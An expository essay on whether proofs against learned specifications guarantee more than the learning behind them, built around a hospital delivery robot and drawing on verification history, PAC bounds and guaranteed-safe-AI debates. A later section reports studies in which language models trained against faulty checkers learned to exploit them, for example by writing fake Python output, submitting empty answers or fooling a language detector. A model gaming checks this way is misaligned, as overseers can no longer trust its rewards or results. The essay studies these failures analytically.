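# Whether verification against a learned specification can guarantee more than the learning behind it

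## Learned specifications and the argument that a proof cannot outdo them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as it should. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, and McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Turing's work to 1948. Such a proof needs a specification, a formal description of which behaviours of the system are acceptable. For most of the field's history, engineers have written specifications by hand.

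Hand-written specifications work well for many machines, but less well where people struggle to put what they want into symbols, as with a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Some researchers have therefore turned to learned specifications, which a computer program infers from demonstrations, human feedback or written text. A learned specification can look just like a hand-written one, and an engineer can prove in the usual way that a system obeys it. But the program had limited evidence and may have inferred the wrong specification. If so, it is not obvious that the proof gives anyone more assurance than the inference already did.

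### Traces, rules and a hospital robot

Suppose a robot carries linen and medicines around a hospital, and the hospital wants it never to enter a corridor while the light over the corridor's door is red. This is the intended specification, the rule that the people concerned want obeyed, whether or not anyone has written it down. Green means go, and both steady red and flashing red mean stop. Staff switch on flashing red a few times a year, when they move an infectious patient.

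On each trip the robot's computer stores a trace, the record of one run: where the robot was at each moment, what the light showed, whether the robot crossed the threshold. A specification accepts some traces and rejects others. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". With □ for "at every moment" and ¬ for "not", the intended rule is

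□((steady red or flashing red) → ¬enter).

Now suppose that nobody writes this down. The engineers instead collect traces from 5,000 trips on which a human operator steered the robot, and give them to a program that looks for a short rule that all the trips obey. The operator stopped at every steady red light. On none of the trips did the robot reach a door while its light was flashing. The program returns

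□(steady red → ¬enter).

This rule fits the logs perfectly, but so does the intended one, and another 5,000 trips without a flashing light would not distinguish them. The program selected between them by length, taking the shorter formula.

A trace in which the robot rolls under a flashing red light is a false acceptance, because the learned specification accepts a behaviour that the intended one forbids. The opposite error, a false rejection, would occur if the program had learned a rule that also stops the robot at doors with a dead bulb, which the hospital allows it to pass through. False rejections mostly cause delays, while false acceptances can hurt people. A specification with no false acceptances is called sufficient, even if it is stricter than necessary, because obeying it implies obeying the intended specification. "Enter only on steady green" would be sufficient for this hospital.

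Last, the verifier takes a description of the robot, a model of its surroundings and a specification, and checks mathematically that the specification accepts every trace the modelled robot can produce. If the check fails, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, which is a trace that violates the specification. Let T be the set of traces the modelled robot can produce, L the set the learned specification accepts, and I the set the intended specification accepts. A successful check proves T ⊆ L, but the hospital wants T ⊆ I. To derive this from the proof, somebody has to establish L ⊆ I, meaning that the learned specification is sufficient. The verifier cannot establish this because it is not given I.

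Rules can also be learned from feedback or text, and these can fail at the same spot as rules learned from demonstrations. With feedback, nurses might watch pairs of recorded runs and mark the one they prefer. A program then uses their choices to fit a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, and a cut-off on the score turns it into a rule. If no nurse ever watched a run with a flashing light, the score for such runs is a guess. With text, a language model might translate a line from the staff handbook, "Robots stop at red lights", into logic, a process called autoformalization. The translation must either count a flashing light as red or not, a question the handbook's author may never have considered.

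Feedback and demonstrations have a harder problem than gaps in the sample. In their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which mostly favours formal guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) concede that most data sources do not determine a unique reward function even in the limit of infinite data. They add that many learning methods are very sensitive to their assumptions about the people who supplied the data, and that people typically cannot interpret the learned reward model. They conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can be a reliable source of specifications.

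### The argument in premises

The case against expecting much from a proof is short:

1. The proof shows that the system, as its engineers have modelled it, obeys the learned specification.
2. Whether the learned specification is sufficient for the intended one is an empirical matter, and the evidence on it is whatever went into the inference.
3. So the proof cannot justify more confidence in the system's safety than people may already place in the inference.

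One might call this the inheritance argument, since the proof inherits the doubts about the rule. The argument still allows someone to be more confident in the robot than in its rule. For example, the robot may have a controller that brakes at anything that blinks, which makes it safe under flashing lights even though its rule is wrong. But that extra confidence comes from knowledge of the controller, not from the proof.

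"Confidence in the inference" also needs a definition, because safety requires only that the learned rule be strict enough, not that it match the intended one. An engineer can be far surer that "enter only on steady green" is strict enough than that it is exactly what the hospital wants, though a robot following a rule stricter than intended will sometimes wait for no reason.

People who ask whether a proof can guarantee more than the learning behind it might also mean the training of the robot's controller, rather than the inference of its rule. A proof can guarantee more than that training does. Suppose the controller is a neural network that stopped at steady red lights in 99.9 per cent of tests. An engineer can add a simple checker between the network and the wheels to block any move into a corridor under a steady red light, and can prove that the checker works. The robot then obeys the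 learned rule in every case the model covers, however erratic the network is. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this. Their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI system, and the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system's inner workings. The inheritance argument therefore applies to the learning of the rule, but not to the training of the controller.

Training can still interact badly with the rule, because a controller rewarded for fast deliveries will tend to find whatever the rule fails to forbid. If corridors are empty during patient transfers, the quickest route may run under a flashing light, and the robot may then routinely use a gap in the rule that hardly mattered when a human was steering. A proxy that tracks what people care about in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, a pattern that Dalrymple and colleagues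 describe as Goodhart's law. They infer that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning. The error rate that engineers measure on the operator's old logs may therefore be a poor guide to how often the trained robot will exploit the error.

### The dispute of 1979 and 1988

Computer scientists were arguing about most of this long before anyone learned specifications from data. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued, mainly on sociological grounds, that program verification was bound to fail. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by retelling it, using it and finding new proofs of it, and nobody will do that with a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. This objection is weaker now because software can check formal proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that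 a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to do it.

Two briefer remarks in the 1979 paper have held up better. The first is that a program is formal and the requirement behind it is informal, so the transition between them "must necessarily be informal", which is an early form of premise 2. The second is that a proof that a program matches its specification is worth something only if people derived the two separately, whereas in practice designers adjust each to fit the other. Learned specifications make this worry more serious. If the hospital trains the robot's controller on the same 5,000 trips from which it inferred the rule, neither will reflect any experience of a flashing light, because none appeared in those trips. The verifier will still report that the controller and the rule agree perfectly, since both came from the same incomplete data.

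They also worried about complacency. Designers who believe that a structure is provably right tend to remove its redundancies, so when it does fail, it fails badly. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling exceptions, on the grounds that run-time errors should not occur in verified programs.

The journal printed a batch of letters that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, stated the inheritance argument plainly. He wrote that a verifier needs the specification in machine-readable form, so it can show only that two encodings do the same thing, not that either meets the "elusive intentions" of the people who asked for the system. Richard Hill, who wrote statistical software, thought specification errors were much more serious than bugs because,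 by definition, neither testing nor proof can catch them. In his experience users found them very quickly, but fixing them was often extremely expensive. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which enhancements for users took 40 per cent of the maintenance effort, while emergency fixes and debugging took 17 per cent. This is loose evidence, since it combines requirements that were wrong from the start with wishes that changed later. Still, it suggests that most maintenance effort did not go into fixing the kind of bugs a proof rules out.

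The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures. A program runs on a physical machine, and no theorem establishes what a physical machine will do. He therefore concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. The article caused some anger, and *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the field by supposing that it aimed at an absolute guarantee of correctness.

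Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, similarly holds that the argument works only against someone who claims that verification lets engineers give up testing. He reports that the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full formal proof, still tests, among other things, code whose correctness the proof assumes, configurations outside the proof, timing, and whether the programming interface is what its designers intended. The last of these is a test of the specification. Paulson also mentions a study that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a C compiler, and says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code. If he is right, proof does very well what it is supposed to do under premise 1, and the failures in verified systems come from their assumptions.

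### Guaranteed safe AI

Those assumptions are of two kinds, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents write, names the ways they fail. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and the stated requirement, and a model gap is a difference between the real world and the model of it. The missing flashing light is a requirement gap, while a sensor that reads red as green in low sun would be a model gap. In one of the paper's cases, the model of a test environment described it as isolated, but a misconfiguration made this false, and the AI models under test treated real targets as simulated.

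The paper's central claim about the model gap is that trying to certify that it is closed leads to a regress. Engineers would have to show that their model represents every condition in the world that could matter. They could write a formal specification of the world and prove things from it, but that specification is itself a model. Formalization can therefore expose assumptions and narrow the gap, but it cannot certify that the gap is closed. The exception, which matters for modest systems, is where people explicitly bound both what they want and what the world can do. The hospital could list the three states that the light's circuit allows and have a manager rule on each. That would close the requirement gap for this one rule because a person supplied the missing fact, and the proof would have contributed nothing to closing it.

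The dispute is liveliest over guaranteed safe AI, the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues set out. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three things: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof of perfect compliance or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

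In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, objected that with this scheme "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal methods as one tool among several. But someone would still have to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound, and he would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. He did not single out learned specifications, but the objection applies to them fairly readily, because the question of whether the robot is safe becomes the question of whether the inferred rule is right.

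The world model attracts the most criticism. A proof is about symbols, and no model fully captures a hospital, a road or a human body, so sceptics say that anything proved about physical behaviour is only an estimate. Defenders of the programme answer that the model does not have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. It may also include things that cannot. This answer is sound as far as it goes, but a model that includes too much can leave the verifier unable to prove anything useful. If the model lets any pedestrian step into the road at any moment, for example, then every car journey can end in an accident.

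Much then depends on how ambitious the specification is. Hatfield-Dodds criticized a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that what they make is safe for humans, which he thought would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more modest example, machines that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens. This is much more feasible because the specification doesn't have to define "safe for humans". But someone still has to list the pathogens, and any that they leave off would be falsely accepted.

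The most interesting reply to the inheritance argument comes from the definition itself, which allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single rule. Suppose the inference program returns both formulas that fit the logs, "steady red" and "any red", and the verifier checks the robot against each. If the robot passes both checks, it obeys the intended rule, and nobody had to know which candidate was right. In general, it is enough that one member of the set is sufficient. This is a real gain, because it requires less than picking the right rule. However, a robot that must satisfy many candidate rules at once may hardly be able to move. And if the logging software recorded flashing red as "other", the candidates may all omit it, in which case checking against more of them would not help.

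The same method works for world models, but the guaranteed confidence shrinks as the run gets longer. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection would apply to any way of making AI safe, since all of them rely on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. Similarly, they argue that most approaches need some formal statement of what the system should aim at. This seems right, but it shows only that their approach is no worse than the others in this respect. To show that it is better, they need explicit assumptions to be easier to check than hidden ones, which is a claim more about engineers and users than about logic.

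The methods for checking specifications are also immature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats specifying what a system should do, validating that this is desirable and verifying that the system does it as separate tasks. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intent into machine-checkable statements has not yet become a recognisable engineering discipline. Meanwhile, proofs are becoming easier to produce. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* from ARIA, the British research agency that funds much of this work, describes an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts very quickly. If the toolkit succeeds, verified systems will become common, and a growing share of the remaining doubt will lie in specifications and models.

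### What would count as a stronger guarantee

Whether a proof adds anything depends on the comparison. For the hospital, the fair comparison is the same robot with a controller trained on the same logs but no proof.

The simplest measure is how often the robot breaks the intended rule. Say the unverified robot enters under a steady red light 10 times in every 100,000 door crossings, and under a flashing one twice. A sound proof that the robot follows the learned rule would eliminate the 10 violations under steady red but not the 2 under flashing red. Cutting violations from 12 to 2 is a large improvement, even though the learned rule is faulty. If the proof lets engineers justify a lower upper limit on violations than they could without it, it provides a stronger guarantee in this sense. That limit can't fall below 2 until someone corrects the rule, and it could even rise if managers took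 the word "verified" as a reason to remove the porter who used to watch the door.

A guarantee can also be stronger because it rests on fewer assumptions. Tests of the unverified robot support predictions only for conditions like those of the tests. The proof that it stops at steady red also holds at night, in a new wing and in traffic that no log contains, as long as the model of the robot and the light still fits. The learned rule itself still depends on the data, because statistical bounds can limit how often it is wrong only for situations drawn from the same source. Distribution shift, a difference between those situations and the ones that the deployed robot meets, therefore threatens only the claim that the rule is right, whereas without the proof it also threatens the claim that the robot follows the rule.

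The remaining measure is how easily people can find the mistakes that are left. Contrary to premise 2, the evidence about a rule need not end with the data that produced it, because people can also examine the rule itself. A ward manager can read a one-line formula about steady red lights, in translation if necessary, and object to it, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. People need not spot the mistakes unaided, either. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For the hospital, such a case would be a short trace of a robot passing under a flashing red light, and any nurse on the ward could say whether this is allowed.

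## Adding the errors of the proof and the specification

A robot can break the hospital's intended rule in two ways. It can break the learned rule at the same time, by entering a corridor under a steady red light. Or it can obey the learned rule and still do something the hospital forbids, such as entering under a flashing one. These cover every case, because each run either obeys the learned rule or doesn't. Let t be the trace of a run picked at random, and let L and I again be the sets of traces that the learned and the intended specifications accept. Then

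P(t ∉ I) = P(t ∉ L and t ∉ I) + P(t ∈ L and t ∉ I).

The first term on the right cannot exceed P(t ∉ L), so

P(t ∉ I) ≤ P(t ∉ L) + P(t ∈ L and t ∉ I).

The chance that the robot violates the intended specification is at most the chance that it violates the learned one plus the chance of a false acceptance. If the engineers' model of the robot is right, a sound proof reduces the chance of violating the learned specification to zero, but it does not change the chance of a false acceptance.

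Suppose the hospital tests an early prototype on an infection ward, where flashing lights are common. On 4 per cent of its trips the robot enters under a steady red light. On another 0.5 per cent it stops at every steady red light but enters under a flashing one. The inequality gives a bound of 4.5 per cent. The engineers then fit a checker that makes the robot wait at steady red lights, and prove that the checker works. If the robot otherwise behaves as before, the bound drops to 0.5 per cent.

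### Rules that are too strict

In this example the bound is exact, because the hospital also forbids everything that the learned rule forbids. Suppose instead that the program had learned a stricter rule, which also stops the robot at doors with a dead bulb, and that the prototype goes through such a door on a further 3 per cent of trips. Those trips break the learned rule, so the bound before verification rises to 7.5 per cent, while the true rate of violations stays at 4.5 per cent. After verification the robot also waits at doors with a dead bulb, and the bound is 0.5 per cent, as before. The false rejections now delay some linen deliveries but no longer raise the bound.

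Not all the uncertainty of the inference therefore carries over to the proof. If an engineer sees a 60 per cent chance that the program has found exactly the intended rule, and a 39 per cent chance that it has found a rule stricter than the hospital needs, only the remaining 1 per cent bears on safety.

This works only where waiting is safe. If the hospital also wants blood to reach the operating theatre within ten minutes, a robot carrying blood that gets stuck at a dead bulb violates the intended specification. The learned rule does not mention blood, so it accepts the trip. The inequality still holds, but the delay counts as a false acceptance and so falls under the term that the proof does not address.

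### How often the verified robot meets the gap

The drop from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent also assumed that the robot would otherwise behave as before. The 4 per cent of trips that used to run under a steady red light now have to end some other way. If the robot waits, the figure still falls to 0.5 per cent. If it turns round and looks for another door, it may find one with a flashing light. In the worst case, every one of those trips becomes a false acceptance, and the figure returns to 4.5 per cent despite the proof. The engineers therefore need the false-acceptance rate of the verified robot, but they have measured only the prototype's.

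Suppose that no wrongly accepted trace is more than C times as likely with the verified robot as it was in the trial data. Summing over all such traces shows that the verified robot's false-acceptance rate is at most C times the rate measured in the trial. If the measured rate is 0.5 per cent, C = 20 gives a bound of 10 per cent, while C = 200 gives a bound of 100 per cent, which is useless because no rate can exceed it.

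Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, use almost the same quantity. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a "concentrability coefficient" as the largest ratio, over all combinations of situation and action, between how often the desired controller produces the combination and how often the data contain it. This coefficient is never below 1, because the controller's frequencies and the data's each add up to one, so the controller can't produce every combination less often than it appears in the data. The hospital's C covers only the wrongly accepted traces, so it can fall below 1 if the verified robot avoids them.

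The coefficient applies to one particular controller. A stronger version must hold for every possible controller, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requires data that adequately cover all combinations of situation and action. The hospital needs something close to the stronger version if it means to retrain the controller every month while keeping the old rule and the old measurement.

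No finite C helps if the data contain no examples of the gap. The operator's 5,000 trips included no flashing light, so the false-acceptance rate on those logs is zero, and so is any multiple of it. That zero can't be used to bound the rate for a robot that does meet flashing lights.

### How training can widen the gap

A controller trained for fast deliveries tends to find the short cuts that its rule does not forbid, and this raises C. Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds that a trip includes a short cut under a flashing light. If 0.5 per cent of trips include one at the start, 56 per cent do after eight rounds, and C exceeds 110 even though the proof remains valid.

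Something similar happens when language models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checking program, which plays the part of the learned rule, marks each of the model's answers, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when such checkers make mistakes. They concluded that the rate of mistakes matters less than whether the model can learn to exploit them. Random mistakes do little harm. In one experiment, a model trained with the verdict flipped on 40 per cent of questions still scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test, against 76 per cent with correct verdicts. This gives little reassurance about learned specifications, because a formula that wrongly accepts a trace will accept it every time, so its mistakes aren't random.

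Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to do sums with decimals, using checkers that they had designed to make repeatable mistakes. One checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 of 500 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, which left them little to learn from. When the researchers halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value, the checker started with a lower error rate but training went worse. Another checker accepted anything containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code with an invented result, and by Gupta and Joshi's figures 0.6 per cent of its answers ended up correct, compared with 85.6 per cent under a flawless checker.

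False rejections did much less damage in the same experiments. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. Not every false acceptance spread. If a phrase was rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers, the models used it less as training went on, which corresponds to a C below 1.

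Models can also exploit mistakes that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly by submitting empty answers, which the judge accepted. They also warn that almost all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of answers. One checker accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers from a weaker model and 83 per cent of those from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate how often a model in training will find exploitable mistakes, though nobody has measured this directly.

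Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a milder outcome. He trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks, once with the benchmark's own tests, about three per task, and once with about a hundred per task. The short test suites accepted some wrong programs, so training rewarded those programs every time they appeared. But their share did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800, and in one family of models it fell. On new tasks, the main model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower when trained with the short suites than with the long ones. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before this training, and Zhang found no sign that it had taught them to cheat.

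The two results may differ because the gaps were of different kinds. In the arithmetic experiments one trick worked on every question, whereas Zhang's gaps were specific to particular tasks, and each needed its own wrong program. The hospital's gap is more like the arithmetic one, since a robot that has learned to roll under one flashing light can do the same at every door. But in all these experiments the checker's approval was the reward, while a verified robot gets nothing for obeying its rule. It will seek out wrongly accepted routes only if they are quicker, which engineers could check on a floor plan.

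They can also collect better data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound on the loss from optimising a model against an imperfect judge. The bound depends on the judge's error on the data and a coverage factor similar to C. More labels reduce the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large if the optimised model reaches situations missing from the data, so the paper's method focuses on choosing data that keep the factor small. For the hospital, this would mean asking nurses to review trips made by the verified robot, and asking them again after each retraining. C is then 1 for the controller whose trips they reviewed, as long as it works in the same conditions.

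### Proofs that rest on many learned rules

So far the proof has relied on one learned rule. A real robot might need forty, covering lifts, beds, trolleys, wet floors and so on, and the argument that it is safe might use all of them as premises. Suppose each premise has a 0.5 per cent chance of being false. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how doubts of this kind pass through a valid argument. He called the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, U. The main theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits originally to Suppes in 1966, is that a valid conclusion is no more uncertain than its premises put together:

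U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise n).

The proof takes two steps. First, a valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false. Second, the probability that at least one premise is false is no more than the sum of each premise's probability of being false. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the second step with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities of two premises, both premises are true with probability at least 0.7, so the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2.

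The two-term inequality is the case with two premises, "this run obeys the learned rule" and "this run is not a false acceptance". Together they entail that the run obeys the intended rule. If a valid argument has forty premises, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being false, its conclusion has at most a 20 per cent chance of being false.

*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) examines when the limit is reached. If an argument needs all its premises, its conclusion can be as uncertain as the sum of their uncertainties, which happens when no two premises fail together. With 200 such premises, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being false, the conclusion could be certain to be false. For the forty rules, 20 per cent is the worst case. If the rules fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰,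 or about 18 per cent. If they all fail on the same trips, perhaps because a single faulty camera feeds all of them, it is 0.5 per cent.

A conclusion can be more reliable if the argument for it doesn't need every premise. Adams and Levine's example is a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 report that they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer, so nobody should trust it, but the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats doesn't depend on any single answer. A sharper version of the theorem accounts for this by giving each premise a weight between 0 and 1. An essential premise has weight 1, an irrelevant one has weight 0, and two premises that can replace each other have weight ½ each.

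For example, suppose the robot detects red lights both by camera and by a radio signal from the door, and stops if either detects one. Each detector is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the brakes fail 1 per cent of the time. The plain sum is 5 per cent. The weighted sum is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 2, or 3 per cent. If the two detectors fail independently, the true figure is about 1.04 per cent, because both miss the same light once in 2,500 times.

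Adams and Levine did not want to assume that errors are independent, because that is a claim about the world that needs its own evidence. They called an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is logically valid but its conclusion is probable only on the assumption that errors are independent. Engineers who learn both detectors from the same logs risk making such an argument. A shared blind spot does no extra harm when all the rules have to be right, because several errors then fall on the same trip. But if one detector is meant to back up the other, a shared blind spot makes both fail together.

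### What the half per cent is a probability of

Adams's theorem holds for any probabilities, whether they are frequencies or degrees of belief. For learned rules, a natural choice is the probability used in PAC-semantics, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard that learning theory sets for a rule inferred from examples. Such a rule can have exceptions, so Valiant replaced truth with a weaker property. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) defines a rule as (1 − ε)-valid if it holds with probability at least 1 − ε for an example drawn from a fixed distribution D.

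Valiant had shown that conclusions reached by chaining learned rules are still approximately valid, with a somewhat larger error. Juba observed that the same is true of any valid argument. If the premises are (1 − ε₁)-valid, (1 − ε₂)-valid and so on under the same D, the conclusion is (1 − ε′)-valid, where ε′ is the sum of the individual errors. This is Adams's theorem again, with D supplying the probabilities. Juba also proved that this sum is the best possible bound without knowing more about D. Unless some premise follows from the others, there is a distribution in which each premise fails on a separate set of cases.

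The meaning of an error rate depends on what counts as one case. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a rule that all squirrels are grey. For this rule to be 0.9-valid, at least 90 per cent of possible worlds must contain no squirrel of another colour, which is much more demanding than 90 per cent of squirrels being grey. If a case is a whole trip, a rule that is 99.5 per cent valid holds at every door on 99.5 per cent of trips. If an engineer instead counts each door as a case, and each trip passes thirty doors, the same 0.5 per cent error rate could mean that the robot goes wrong on up to 15 per cent of its trips.

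The other condition is that all the errors refer to the same distribution. If the engineers measured the lift rule in the old wing and the bed rule in the new one, they cannot simply add the two figures. If training or a move to another building changes the distribution, the sum must be multiplied by the factor C. The forty rules start at 20 per cent, so their guarantee becomes worthless once C reaches 5, whereas the guarantee for a single rule becomes worthless only when C reaches 200.

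### Several candidate rules at once

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to check the robot against several candidate rules. If the intended rule is among them, the chance that the robot breaks it is at most the combined probability of the candidates the robot hasn't been proved to obey. Suppose the program returns three candidates for the hospital's rule: "don't enter on steady red" with probability 0.90, "don't enter on any red" with 0.07, and "enter only on steady green" with 0.03. A proof that the robot obeys the first candidate leaves up to a 10 per cent chance that it breaks the intended rule. A proof for the first two leaves up to 3 per cent, and a proof for all three leaves none. If an engineer sets aside 2 per cent for "none of these", checking more of the list can't bring the limit below 2 per cent.

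These percentages are not accident rates. If the hospital means "any red", a robot that obeys only the first candidate makes an error every time it enters under a flashing red light, but appears to work perfectly until then. The candidates also differ in strictness. The least probable one allows entry only on steady green, and a robot that obeys it also obeys the other two. The engineers could therefore remove all the doubt by verifying that candidate alone, but deliveries would then have to wait wherever a bulb was dead.

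Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, tested this on a robot that sets a dinner table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order because they were stacked. A program had inferred 25 candidate rules in temporal logic from 30 human demonstrations, and the true rule was only the fourth most probable. Shah and colleagues trained controllers to satisfy different numbers of candidates and ran each controller 20,000 times in simulation.

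| Candidate rules used in training | Violations of the true rule | Different placing orders used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most probable) | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable rule left out one of the ordering constraints, and a controller trained on it alone got the order wrong about half the time. Adding two more candidates almost eliminated the violations, even though the true rule was still not on the list, presumably because one of them contained the missing constraint. Since a list can prevent violations without containing the true rule, the 10 per cent and 3 per cent in the hospital example are upper limits. With all 25 candidates there could be no false acceptances, because the true rule was one of them, so the last 3 violations must be controller errors, the kind that a proof removes. The most cautious controller, however, used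 fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid ways to set the table (right-hand column).

With a table and eight objects, a robot can obey every candidate specification and still finish the job. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes this as unusual, because demonstrations are often compatible with infinitely many constraints, and in most realistic settings, such as a robot arm in a cluttered home, no plan satisfies them all. Their method therefore lets the robot make plans that are safe with a chosen probability and revise its beliefs about the constraints as it moves.

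Their method computes such probabilities from the ones that the engineers assign before seeing any data. It deletes every candidate that the demonstrations contradict and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the hospital, the 5,000 trips contradict none of the three candidates, so if the engineers began with 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, those figures don't change. A colleague who began with equal probabilities for the three would, with the same logs and the same proof, put the doubt about a robot verified only for "steady red" at up to 67 per cent.

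## Statistical bounds on how often a learned specification is wrong

Learning theory gives a bound on how often a learned rule gives the wrong verdict on a trace, and the bound does not depend on prior probabilities for the candidate rules. It follows from a simple argument about sampling.

### How many examples a rule needs

*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (Chen, Lii and colleagues, 2015) explains the argument with a shipment of goods. An inspector picks r items at random and finds no defects. If more than a fraction ε of the shipment were defective, the chance of finding none would be below (1 − ε)ʳ. For ε = 1 per cent and r = 299, this bound is just under 5 per cent. The inspector can therefore report, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of the shipment is defective.

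A nurse could inspect a rule in the same way, by judging 299 random trips and comparing her verdicts with the rule's outputs. This works only if the engineers chose the rule before they sampled the trips. A learning program picks a rule because it fits the examples, and with enough candidates, some bad ones will fit by luck. Suppose the program chooses among 2²⁰ formulas, about a million, and each is wrong on slightly more than 1 per cent of trips. About 52,000 of them would match all 299 verdicts.

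The program therefore needs more examples. Let H be the class of candidate rules, |H| their number and m the number of examples. A candidate that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any such candidate survives is at most |H| times as large. To keep it below δ, the program needs

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

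This is the PAC bound for a finite class. With 2²⁰ candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 13.86 and 3.00, so 1,686 examples are enough. The size of the class affects this number much less than the error rate does. Doubling the class adds only 70 examples, but for an error rate of one in a million, the program would need about 17 million.

The bound assumes that H contains a rule that gives the right verdict on every trace, that each example is correctly labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, and that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution on which the engineers measure ε. Under these assumptions, with 95 per cent confidence, any rule in H that fits all 1,686 examples gives the wrong verdict on at most 1 per cent of trips, counting false acceptances and false rejections together. The 95 per cent means that if the engineers repeated the whole exercise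 with new examples, at most one repetition in twenty would produce a rule that errs on more than 1 per cent of trips.

A learned rule can ignore flashing lights and still meet an error bound of 1 per cent. If the robot enters under a flashing light on 1 trip in 2,000, such a rule is wrong on 0.05 per cent of trips, a twentieth of what the bound allows. Retraining the controller can then multiply that 0.05 per cent by the factor C.

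The assumptions can also fail. If no candidate formula mentions flashing lights, H may not contain a correct rule. The program could then estimate every candidate's error rate to within one percentage point, but by a standard inequality this takes about 88,000 examples. It is less work to let the program learn a rule by any method and then have the nurse judge 299 fresh trips, because the shipment argument does not depend on where the rule came from.

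Faulty records are harder to handle. Most methods for learning temporal formulas assume that the trace itself is correct, and at most allow for wrong labels. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) instead groups each recorded trace with every trace that differs from it in at most k recorded facts, and looks for a short formula that fits at least one trace in each group. The resulting formulas came closer to the true ones than those of a method that assumed the records were correct. But the engineers have to know k, and the groups grow quickly as k increases. A trace with four facts at each of 50 moments belongs to a group of 201 traces for k = 1 and 20,101 for k = 2.

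### Learning an automaton by asking questions

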